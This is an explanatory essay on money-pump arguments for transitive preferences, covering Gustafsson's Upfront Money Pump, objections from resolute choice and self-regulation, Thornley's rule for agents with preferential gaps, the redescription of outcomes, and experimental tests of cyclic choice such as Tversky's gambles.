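The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so he would take B, which he prefers. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, and he prefers A−, so he accepts the first offer. He pays $20 for A, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

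The agent needs less trust in himself here than in the earlier pump, because the proof doesn't rely on how he would behave after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first two offers would both be rational. He would then still be rational at the third offer and would take C. But if he could foresee this, refusing B would have been irrational, since he prefers B to C. This contradicts the supposition. So if refusing the first offer is rational, he will accept the second and get B. But he prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer is not rational.

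The same design works for cycles of any length. It can also take any amount of money from the agent if his preferences stay the same however much he has lost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version in which an agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer, because each refusal would save him only a cent and lead to an option he likes less. Few people would keep the same preferences after such losses, but the argument requires only one small payment.

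### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump depends on several assumptions besides the cycle:

- The agent would pay a small price to have one of the options he prefers.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on what he can still reach, not on options he has already passed up.
- He stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, as long as he has made no irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
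- Preferences that would force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.
- The series of offers is possible.

Gustafsson makes the first assumption about every strict preference, arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. The professor would be an exception if his threshold were exactly $500. He would then prefer A to B but wouldn't give up a dollar for it, because that would widen the salary gap to $501 and he would choose by salary. The dean could still exploit him by starting him with C. He would give up up to $499 to keep C rather than take A, so the dean could ask for that first, then offer A, then B. The pump works as long as the agent would still have at least one of the preferences in the cycle after a small payment.

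A money pump for Parfit's mere addition case would have to offer the same additional people by different routes. This would be impossible if a person's exact causal history were essential to who they are, a view Gustafsson considers and rejects.

The money-pump argument also concerns preference, not betterness. Rachels thinks betterness can be cyclic, but that a rational person may refuse to swap an outcome for a better one when the whole cycle is available. Someone who agrees with him can accept the argument's conclusion about cyclic preferences and still believe that betterness can be cyclic.

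### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even when one would choose differently without it. A resolute professor could plan to refuse all three upfront offers and end up with A. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when he can have C and prefers it. Gustafsson considers several ways he might keep to his plan:

- He might refuse C while still preferring it. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because his preferences already reflect everything he cares about.
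- He might change his preferences so that he no longer wants C. But then he has given up the cycle, as the argument says he should.
- He might make himself unable to accept, like Odysseus at the mast. This adds an option that the original problem does not contain, and the option could cost more than the dean's fee.
- He might care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it, especially as the professor already preferred C to A when he made it.

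The reply to the first suggestion depends on the assumption that only reachable options matter, which a resolute person denies. She can also point out that her policy gets her A, while following Gustafsson's reasoning would get her A−. So even if he is right that she acts irrationally at the last offer, her cyclic preferences have not harmed her.

### Memory and self-regulation

A person who has been round the cycle once might refuse to go round again. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the arguments assume an agent cares only about the state he ends up in, not the history that led to it. Similarly, *A confusion about preference orderings* says the arguments assume, among other things, that past trades do not affect what an agent now prefers.

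Remembering his earlier trades can protect the professor from the standard pump, because he may not want to buy back a contract he gave away. In the Upfront Money Pump, however, he pays at the first offer, before he has made any trades. To escape, he would have to prefer B to A− on the grounds that A was still available when he paid. Gustafsson replies that the professor can already predict that he won't keep A, so he should treat it as lost, and that it is irrational to mind exploitation for its own sake. This is less convincing than Gustafsson's reply about past losses, since only the professor's own later choices would prevent him from keeping A.

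In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) suggests that the agent can also avoid exploitation through what Gustafsson calls self-regulation. If he can, the agent avoids any choice that might lead to an outcome he would not have picked from the full list. The professor would never pick A− from a list that included A, so he refuses to pay.

Gustafsson objects that the earlier proof still applies, because refusing leads to B and the professor prefers A− to B. Ahmed answers that a self-regulating agent avoids exploitation even if this makes him irrational. Gustafsson considers this answer irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it is relevant to whether they harm the agent.

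He also designs a pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that will give him A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. The dean first offers to leave him alone for $20 off his salary. If he refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers him the contract he prefers to the one he drew, at $40 off:

| Contract drawn | Offered in exchange | Result if he paid at the start |
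|---|---|---|
| A | C less $40 | A less $20 |
| B | A less $40 | B less $20 |
| C | B less $40 | C less $20 |

He would accept any of these swaps. Refusing at the start therefore leaves him with the same chances of each post as paying does, but costs him $40 instead of $20. Keeping the ticket for free would be better than either, but he can foresee that he won't. Self-regulation can't rule out both paying and refusing, so he pays the $20. This argument is a stronger reply to Ahmed, though it introduces chance, while the original cycle involved only sure outcomes.

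### Rare exploiters and endless offers

Few people meet anyone like the dean. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests several reasons, including that the conditions are too specific, that each trade would earn too little, and that people turn down suspicious offers. If harm means a likely loss of money, the money pump gives little reason to worry about occasional cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson accepts this. He argues that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet, and he doesn't claim that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects. Levy quotes a similar remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. For Lewis, the problem is that someone who would accept such bets has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that she might meet a cunning bookmaker.

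In a 2013 article, Gustafsson gave a version of the argument without an exploiter. An agent with cyclic preferences has to choose once from A, B and C, and whichever she picks, she prefers another. Levy objects that this assumes her preferences between two options carry over to a choice among three. She may prefer C to A when they are the only options, but not when B is available too. She can then pick A without regret, even though her preferences between pairs form a cycle. Removing the exploiter therefore makes the argument depend on how people choose from larger sets. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this dependence by offering two options at a time.

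Another objection is that an exploiter with infinitely many offers could trap anyone, even someone with transitive preferences. Suppose he offers an agent one pay rise after another. She can keep her gains by refusing the next offer, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all the rises and pay a fee. Each rise seems worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all. If it did, she could predict at the first offer that accepting would end in a loss, so accepting would be irrational. She must still stop somewhere and miss a larger rise, but she doesn't end up paying for what she already had.

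### From no cycles to transitivity

Even if the pump rules out every cycle, it does not establish transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Transitivity, together with completeness, requires her to prefer A to C. Ruling out cycles means only that she can't prefer C to A. She could still be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her then, because she doesn't have to swap A for C at the last offer.

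If A and C are tied, Gustafsson adds one more offer. Let C+ be a slightly better version of C that the agent still likes less than B.

| Offer | Accepting gives her | Refusing leads to | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | B | Accept |
| 2 | B | C+ | Accept |
| 3 | C+ | A or C | Accept |
| 4 | C | A | Either |

At the third offer, C+ is better than C and at least as good as A, so accepting is the safe choice. The rest follows as before, and she pays to keep A. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that she must be cautious. If C+ and A are also tied, and she is certain that she would keep A at the fourth offer, she seems to have no need to take C+. She could then refuse every offer and pay nothing. Gustafsson insists that she must still be cautious, because what she will choose later cannot affect what it is rational to choose now.

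This pump does not work on Luce's pattern, in which only one of the three preferences is strict. The earlier coffee drinker has this pattern when she goes by taste alone, since she prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between two lumps and either of the others. Gustafsson's first method is to assume that making one of two tied options slightly worse breaks the tie, which lets him turn her ties into a cycle of strict preferences. But that assumption is itself a form of transitivity, and it may fail. Someone indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston might remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers that ties like this behave like preferential gaps, so the pump he uses against gaps also works against them.

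His second method uses gambles. Suppose a wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker can choose among three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

She prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 on red and is indifferent between them on blue and green. A dominance principle requires her to prefer a gamble that is never worse and is better in at least one case with a positive probability, so she must prefer ticket 1. For the same reason, she must prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. However, if the colours are equally likely, every ticket gives her the same chance of each cup, so she could reasonably be indifferent among the tickets and reject the dominance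 principle.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle but doubts that suitable gambles always exist. One objection is that the probabilities are the agent's own, so the cycle disappears if she is convinced that the wheel can't stop on red. A more serious objection is that her preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing among three peaks of 4,810, 4,633 and 4,061 metres, who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is very fit, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is unfit, all three will be equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest peak to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between the middle peak and each of the others. If the three levels of fitness replace the three colours, only one strict preference among the gambles remains, so there is no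 cycle.

Mongin argues that a wheel doesn't solve this, because the climber's fitness remains uncertain whichever colour comes up. Describing each outcome more fully, to include how fit he is when he climbs, wouldn't help. No wheel can make him moderately fit, so those outcomes can't be prizes on a wheel. Mongin concludes that the extension is valid but does not cover every case.

### Gaps and options already turned down

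The remaining possibility is that she prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Gustafsson rules this out by arguing that all preferential gaps are irrational. The simplest pump against gaps, which he attributes to Chang, works like the earlier pair of swaps from accounting to skydiving and back at a lower salary. But she doesn't have to make both swaps, and if she is cautious she will refuse the first because it might leave her with the lower salary.

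Gustafsson describes a case in which that caution works against her. Let A be a career in accounting and B a career in skydiving. Each minus sign marks one small fee she has paid. The fees are too small to settle any choice between the two careers. She starts with A.

| Offer | Accepting gives her | Refusing leads to | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either |
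| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept |
| 4 | B− | A | Either |

At the third offer, refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so she would accept. At the first offer, refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A−, so she pays the fee.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a rule that protects her: she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. At the second offer, she has turned down A−, so the rule forbids A−−. At the fourth, she has turned down B, so the rule forbids B− and she keeps A. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. She prefers A to A− and does not prefer A− to B, so she refuses the first offer and pays nothing.

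Thornley also argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which choices she will face. Suppose she turns down X and must then choose between Y and Z. The rule would force her to act against a preference only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. But she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and so would have taken X.

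The rule is harder for the professor to follow because it can require him to act against a preference. At the last offer of the Upfront Money Pump, he prefers C to A, but he must keep A because the rule forbids him to take C after turning down B, which he prefers to C. An agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can avoid exploitation without overriding any of them, because she can follow the rule by how she chooses between options where she has no preference.

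Thornley's rule is also less restrictive than the status quo maintenance that Handfield's man followed. Suppose someone can swap her accounting job for a skydiving job, which she doesn't strictly prefer, and then swap that for an accounting job with a higher salary. If she swaps only for something she strictly prefers, she stays in her first job and misses the higher salary. Thornley's rule allows both swaps, so she can get it.

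Gustafsson objects to a similar policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He sees nothing irrational about taking B− at the fourth offer, because B is no longer available. But even if rationality doesn't require the rule, the agent can still choose to follow it and so avoid the loss. Thornley is arguing against the claim that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. He replies that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid such strategies by following his rule, even though no utility function represents their preferences.

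In reply to the title of Thornley's post, a commenter proved that an agent who puts a price on every switch between two states and cannot be money-pumped has no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because it gives every switch a price. Thornley adds that doubts about completeness also apply to Gustafsson's argument for transitivity, which relies on it. Gustafsson's arguments against cycles, including cycles in which some links are ties, avoid these doubts because they do not assume completeness.

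Thornley's proof doesn't cover the agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, since her strict preferences are not transitive. If she turned down A and then had to choose between B and C, the rule would forbid B, even though she prefers it to C. She can avoid this by taking A at the start. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that gaps may themselves lead to non-transitive preferences. He claims this happens under any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps that tells them not to prefer one option to another that never does worse. If he is right, an agent with gaps may have to give up that principle to get the full protection of Thornley's rule. For the agent with a gap between A and C, a utility function can match both of her strict preferences only by closing the gap, because any numbers that put A above B and B above C also put A above C.

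## What counts as the same outcome

The dean can exploit the professor only if contract A is the same outcome whichever contract the professor turns down for it. If the professor counted being a full professor after refusing an extra $500 and being a full professor after refusing an extra $1,000 as different outcomes, his preferences would no longer form a cycle. Any agent with cyclic preferences can distinguish outcomes in this way, so whether the agent's preferences are transitive depends on which outcomes we treat as the same.

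### Maurice and the last apple

Broome gives the example of a traveller called Maurice, which Filipović (2024) examines in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks only a coward would turn down the mountains to do that. He sees turning them down for Rome as cultured, not cowardly.

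These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each of them. Since staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the mountains, we can count it as two outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Staying at home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Visiting Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Staying at home, having turned down the mountains | 1 |

The numbers fit all three of his preferences. Philosophers call this kind of redescription "reindividuation".

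Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing because only one is left. If there were two, she would take one. No ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. But if taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, she ranks taking one of two first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

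The guest's choices do not form a cycle, because one of them involves three options, but a similar example does produce one. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever she leaves. She prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but out of politeness she takes a small apple rather than a big one. The cycle disappears if taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one counts as a different outcome from taking it and leaving an orange.

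Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices themselves, such as her objectives, values or norms. An observer who knew nothing about table manners would wrongly think the guest had contradicted herself.

### Why any cycle can disappear

Redescribing outcomes can make even senseless preferences transitive. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his ranking is transitive, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

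We can make any set of pairwise preferences fit a ranking by labelling each outcome with the alternative it is compared against. With n outcomes, there are n(n−1) labelled outcomes, and each appears in only one comparison. We can then score the preferred outcome in each pair 1 and the other 0, or give them equal scores if the agent is indifferent. Ten outcomes become 90 labelled ones, and every possible set of answers to the 45 comparisons fits a ranking of these, whereas only about one in ten million fits a ranking of the original ten.

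If we allow every redescription of outcomes, any set of preferences can be described as transitive. This is a serious problem for a view that philosophers trace to David Hume, on which no preference is irrational by itself and rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. If any set of preferences counts as consistent, the view implies that no one's preferences are ever irrational.

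If Maurice can choose among all three holidays, staying at home means turning down the mountains, so the table predicts that he will go to Rome. Herb's labels, however, don't predict which share he would choose if all three were available, because "Fiat when the alternatives are Renault and Volkswagen" is a new outcome without a score. A utility function built from such labels only records the answers he has already given.

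### Which differences count

Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier" and ties it to how good the outcomes are. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, staying at home is worse when Maurice has turned them down, so he may count staying at home as two outcomes. Herb may not count Fiat as two outcomes, because the shares he turns down don't affect his return.

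On this principle, redescription does not remove the cycle in the pain spectrum. A year of agony feels the same whether the alternative was slightly milder pain or barely noticeable discomfort, so the sufferer has no reason to count it as two outcomes. Temkin could say that the year's value differs between the two comparisons, but that gives one outcome two values, which is how he explains failures of transitivity.

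What counts as a justifier is less clear in everyday cases. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse without already knowing whether it is reasonable for him to care about that feeling, which is what the principle was supposed to help us decide. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, we also need a reason why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't.

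In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson proposes the "Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference", which treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This is nearly the same as Broome's principle, but Gustafsson has to defend it against the objection that it makes identity intransitive. If the earlier coffee drinker has to be indifferent between cups she can't tell apart, then one lump of sugar is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell neighbouring cups apart by comparing each with a third, so she doesn't have to treat them as the same.

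In his view, the principle lets Maurice care about being a coward, but not about which alternative he turned down. He also uses it to conclude that the professor may not care, for its own sake, that he paid for a contract he could have kept for free. The principle alone doesn't establish either verdict. Someone who minds being made a fool of as much as Maurice minds being a coward would have to be given a further argument that only Maurice's concern is reasonable. Gustafsson accepts that such restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory of decisions.

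### Preferences about impossible choices

The philosopher James Dreier tries to limit redescription without saying what people may care about. In the table, Maurice ranks staying at home without being a coward above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. If his preferences are transitive, he must also prefer staying at home without being a coward to mountaineering. He can imagine this choice but can't face it, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home is cowardly. If he would still prefer the mountains in the imagined choice, his preferences are cyclic even after the redescription.

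Dreier's test therefore rules out some combinations of preferences. Filipović objects that it rules out no pattern of actual choices, since we can always add imagined preferences that complete the ranking. Herb could pass the test by sincerely preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. His actual choices would be as circular as before, and the test would not explain why they were rational.

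Imagined preferences are also a problem for the money-pump argument, because nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". Gustafsson replies that Maurice should treat this second outcome as the same as "staying at home without being a coward", since cowardice is the difference he may care about. Gustafsson thinks someone could offer Maurice that outcome as an alternative to mountaineering. But it is hard to find a case that removes only the cowardice. If a doctor ordered Maurice to rest, for example, staying at home would be respectable, but mountaineering would also be more dangerous.

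A simpler suggestion is to require the agent to use the usual definition of an outcome, a description that includes everything she cares about. Mamou, another philosopher Filipović discusses, argues that an agent then can't escape a cycle by adding details later, because the description is already complete. But Herb cares which shares he turned down, so his complete description would include them from the start. Anyone with cyclic preferences values some outcome differently in different comparisons, and can usually name a feature that explains why.

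Filipović concludes that neither kind of limit works. If the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, almost any preferences can count as transitive. If something else determines this, we need a theory of what is worth caring about, which a consistency requirement can't provide. The results of such a theory may also differ between places, because what counts as cowardly depends partly on culture. This objection is strong against the Humean view but weaker against Broome, who argues that rationality has to restrict what people may prefer.

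### Keeping descriptions coarse

Filipović suggests we stop splitting outcomes this way. For him, an outcome is something a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then a single outcome, and cowardice is one of Maurice's reasons for ranking it below mountaineering. How someone got something can still be part of the outcome. Having $100 from a gift and having $100 from a theft are different outcomes, because a person can end up with either regardless of what else was on offer.

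One argument for coarse descriptions is that fine ones don't protect people from exploitation. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip and considers each offer by itself. He pays to swap the trip for Rome, then pays again to stay at home. When someone then offers him mountaineering, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up where he started. His preferences among the four outcomes in the table are transitive throughout. Broome compares the last offer to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, because he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

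With coarse outcomes, Maurice's preferences are cyclic, and Filipović accepts that they can be rational. He concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement, though it may apply in some kinds of decisions. Maurice could instead follow a rule like the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing" and take the first holiday he finds acceptable. This keeps him from switching endlessly between holidays, but if he finds all three acceptable, he will take whichever he is offered first. The finer description at least gives him a reason to choose Rome. Filipović's proposal stops people from explaining away cyclic preferences, but it leaves anyone who has them without a utility function.

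### States and histories

A similar problem arises when outcomes follow one another in time. The forum post *A confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and moves from A to B to C and back to A. If these states include everything the agent cares about, it is no worse off after going round once, or even 10,000 times, because it is in exactly the same state as when it started.

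The agent loses something only if the states include something it uses up, such as money. Suppose it starts in A with $10 and pays $1 for each move, going to B with $9, C with $8 and back to A with $7. A with $7 is a different outcome from A with $10, and the agent prefers A with $10. Likewise, if the agent cares how long the trip takes, being in A at noon is a different outcome from being in A at six o'clock.

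The post also points out that preferring one state to another is not the same as being willing to move to it. Suppose an agent likes C best, then A, then B, but can reach C only through B. It may leave A for B even though it prefers A. For example, let a day in C be worth 3, a day in A worth 2 and a day in B worth 1:

| Days remaining | Total if it stays in A | Total if it goes to B, then C |
|---|---|---|
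| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

With three days left, the agent does better by going through B. Someone who inferred its preferences from its first move would wrongly conclude that it likes B more than A. Reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents with rewards, avoids this mistake by separating reward, value and policy. The reward function scores each state by itself, the value function scores it by the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, and the policy determines what the agent does.

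One commenter on the post argues that outcomes should be whole histories instead of states. An agent that keeps circling through A, B and C may like that history, just as someone might want to keep travelling between Chicago, New York and San Francisco. The commenter also imagines paying $1 every Saturday to change into a green shirt and $1 every Monday to change back into a red one. Wearing green on Saturday and wearing green on Monday are different outcomes, so these preferences don't form a cycle. They would if, for next Monday, he preferred red to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red.

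The post's author replies that nobody in real life chooses between complete histories, and that a theory about them would have little content, because someone's preferences could change completely from moment to moment without violating it. The commenter answers that we can group together histories that differ only in ways the person doesn't care about. One outcome might then be every history in which he wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000. This makes the choices manageable, but we must again decide which differences count.

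Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, suggests comparing states of the world at one fixed future time. A preference for variety then can't explain away a cycle, since only one state can occur at that time. But two histories that lead to the same state at that time count as the same outcome, even if one involves far more suffering along the way.

### What to settle before asking for comparisons

Someone who wants to build a utility function from pairwise comparisons should decide what the outcomes are before she sees the answers. Otherwise, she can keep splitting them until any cycle disappears. She needs to settle:

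- whether an outcome includes how the person got it and what he turned down, and which of these details count;
- whether it is a state at a particular time, a period or a whole history;
- whether it includes the money and time the person has left;
- whether she is asking which outcome he would rather have or which step he would take next.

If she asks Maurice only whether he prefers staying at home or mountaineering, he has to guess whether turning down the mountains is part of the outcome. She could ask him to compare a week at home after turning down the mountains with a week of mountaineering, with the same amount of money left after each. She could then ask him to imagine the same week at home without any cowardice. If he still prefers mountaineering to that week, but prefers that week to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle even when cowardly and non-cowardly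 weeks at home count as different outcomes.

A person ranking outcomes should add a detail to their descriptions only if she is willing to let it affect her utility function. Each extra detail increases the number of outcomes, so the same number of questions tests her consistency less thoroughly. If each outcome appears in only one comparison, her answers cannot conflict.

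## Whether people's choices are non-transitive

Once the outcomes are settled, an experimenter can look for cycles by asking people to compare the outcomes in pairs. But people often answer the same question differently on different days, so a cycle in someone's answers may come from a mistake or a change of mind rather than cyclic preferences.

People sometimes violate transitivity even when the questions have correct answers. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 people compared motives in pairs, and 8% of the sets of three comparisons violated transitivity. When they ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a true order, 2.6% of the sets did.

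The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how close someone is to having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a ranking of 102 items in which a single comparison is reversed. The reversal creates one three-item cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the top and bottom items.

### Models of noisy choice

An experimenter can learn more by asking each question many times. Let p(A,B) be the proportion of times that someone chooses A over B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 50%. There are then two common ways to extend transitivity to her choices:

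- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least 50%.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

If she chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the weak condition requires her to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 70%.

A random utility model explains why her answers vary. Each time she chooses, every outcome gets its usual score plus random noise, and she picks the outcome with the higher total. In one popular version, the Bradley–Terry model, each outcome has a positive strength s, and the probability of choosing A over B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, she chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 67% of the time, and A over C 86% of the time. The odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 multiply to give 6 to 1. Odds always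 multiply this way in the Bradley–Terry model, so it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and her majority choices can't form a cycle.

Other random utility models allow more varied noise. At any moment, each outcome still has a single number, so a person has a ranking, but it may change from one choice to the next. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility models are equivalent to mixtures of rankings, in which each ranking has some probability of guiding a choice. Such mixtures can violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

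### A cycle from three rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student called Jim who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one nearer to where she has been teaching, and her teaching location changes with the day.

| Day | Her ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
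|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

If Jim offers each pair equally often on each day, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Each choice follows her ranking for that day, but Jim thinks her preferences are cyclic. This is Condorcet's voting paradox again, with days in place of voters.

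Describing the outcomes more fully would remove the puzzle, since a short walk to the library and a long one are different outcomes. But an experimenter can't always see what has changed. A person's mood or hunger might affect her choices as the adviser's location does, so a majority cycle isn't enough to show that her preferences are cyclic.

### The limit on mixtures of rankings

Some patterns of choice are too close to a cycle for any mixture of rankings to produce. Take the three preferences in Jim's cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. A ranking can agree with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three would make it a cycle. The average number of agreements in a mixture is therefore also at most two, and this average is the sum of the three choice probabilities:

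p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The sum must also be at least 1, because a ranking that disagreed with all three preferences would be a cycle in the opposite direction. These limits are called the triangle inequalities. With up to five outcomes, some mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities if and only if every set of three outcomes satisfies these inequalities. With six or more outcomes, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

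Jim's adviser reaches the limit exactly, since three times two-thirds is 2. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. This adviser's majority choices form a ranking, so he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But he chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can fit his choices. If he were choosing by distance, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

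The same reasoning applies to longer cycles and to groups of people. A ranking can agree with at most 25 of the 26 comparisons in Rachels's long pain spectrum, so if everyone has a ranking, the proportions of people who accept each comparison add up to at most 25. Temkin estimates that over 95% of his audiences accept the kinds of judgement that create such a cycle. If exactly 95% accepted each of the 26 comparisons, the sum would be 24.7, so everyone could still have a ranking, with different people rejecting different comparisons. For Rachels's nine headaches, 95% agreement on each comparison would give a sum of 8.55, above the limit of 8, so not everyone could have a ranking.

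Staying within the limit does not show that someone has transitive preferences. Suppose that two-thirds of the time a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the rest of the time she has the opposite cycle. She never has a ranking, but her choice proportions are the same as those of Jim's adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of non-transitive preferences might also explain the data, but they prefer mixtures of rankings because these are simpler. Choice proportions alone cannot show whether someone's preferences are transitive unless they break the limit.

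### Tversky's gambles and the reanalysis

In the best-known experiment on cyclic preferences, Tversky (1969) offered people five gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. In Regenwetter and colleagues' version, which converts the prizes to 2007 dollars, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. They compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between so they wouldn't remember their answers. He took them to prefer whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often, and concluded that people could have non-transitive preferences.

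In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the triangle inequalities. The choices of six of the eight people violated at least one inequality, but only one person's violations were larger than chance could easily explain.

They also examined 107 sets of pooled answers, each combining the choices of many respondents. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as one would expect by chance at the 5% level. These data included May's 1954 experiment, in which people compared hypothetical marriage partners. The partners were sure outcomes, but each person compared each pair only once, so a cycle could have been a mistake. Pooling doesn't solve this problem, because if half the respondents had one cycle and half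 had its opposite, every choice would be split evenly and the pooled data would stay within the limits.

Regenwetter and colleagues also ran an experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student compared three sets of five gambles, with 20 repetitions of every pair. One set offered gift certificates for things like coffee or paperback books instead of cash. Just one student broke the limits significantly, in two of the 54 tests. In simulations with choice probabilities outside the limits, the test detected the violation 77% of the time, so if the students had strong, stable cycles in their preferences, it probably would have detected many of them.

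Tversky's other experiment is more relevant to sure outcomes. As Davies describes it, people chose between college applicants scored on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated in a preliminary session how large a difference in ability each person would ignore. He then built sets of five applicants in which neighbouring applicants differed in ability by less than that. Each person compared every pair three times. A lexicographic semiorder fitted the choices of 11 of the 15 people better than weak stochastic transitivity did. In interviews afterwards, none of them realised that their preferences were non-transitive.

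This result suggests that cycles occur among sure outcomes when someone designs the options to produce them. But Tversky compared the semiorder with weak stochastic transitivity, which a mixture of rankings can violate. Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse this experiment, because three answers per pair were too few for their test.

### Repeated choices between sure outcomes

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested preferences over both sure outcomes and lotteries. Their 43 participants included 13 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a part of the brain involved in judging value. Each participant compared five artworks, five brands of chocolate bar and five gambles, seeing each pair 15 times.

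| Options | Tests | Significant violations of the triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Artworks and chocolate bars (sure outcomes) | 86 | 1 |
| Gambles (lotteries) | 43 | 5 |

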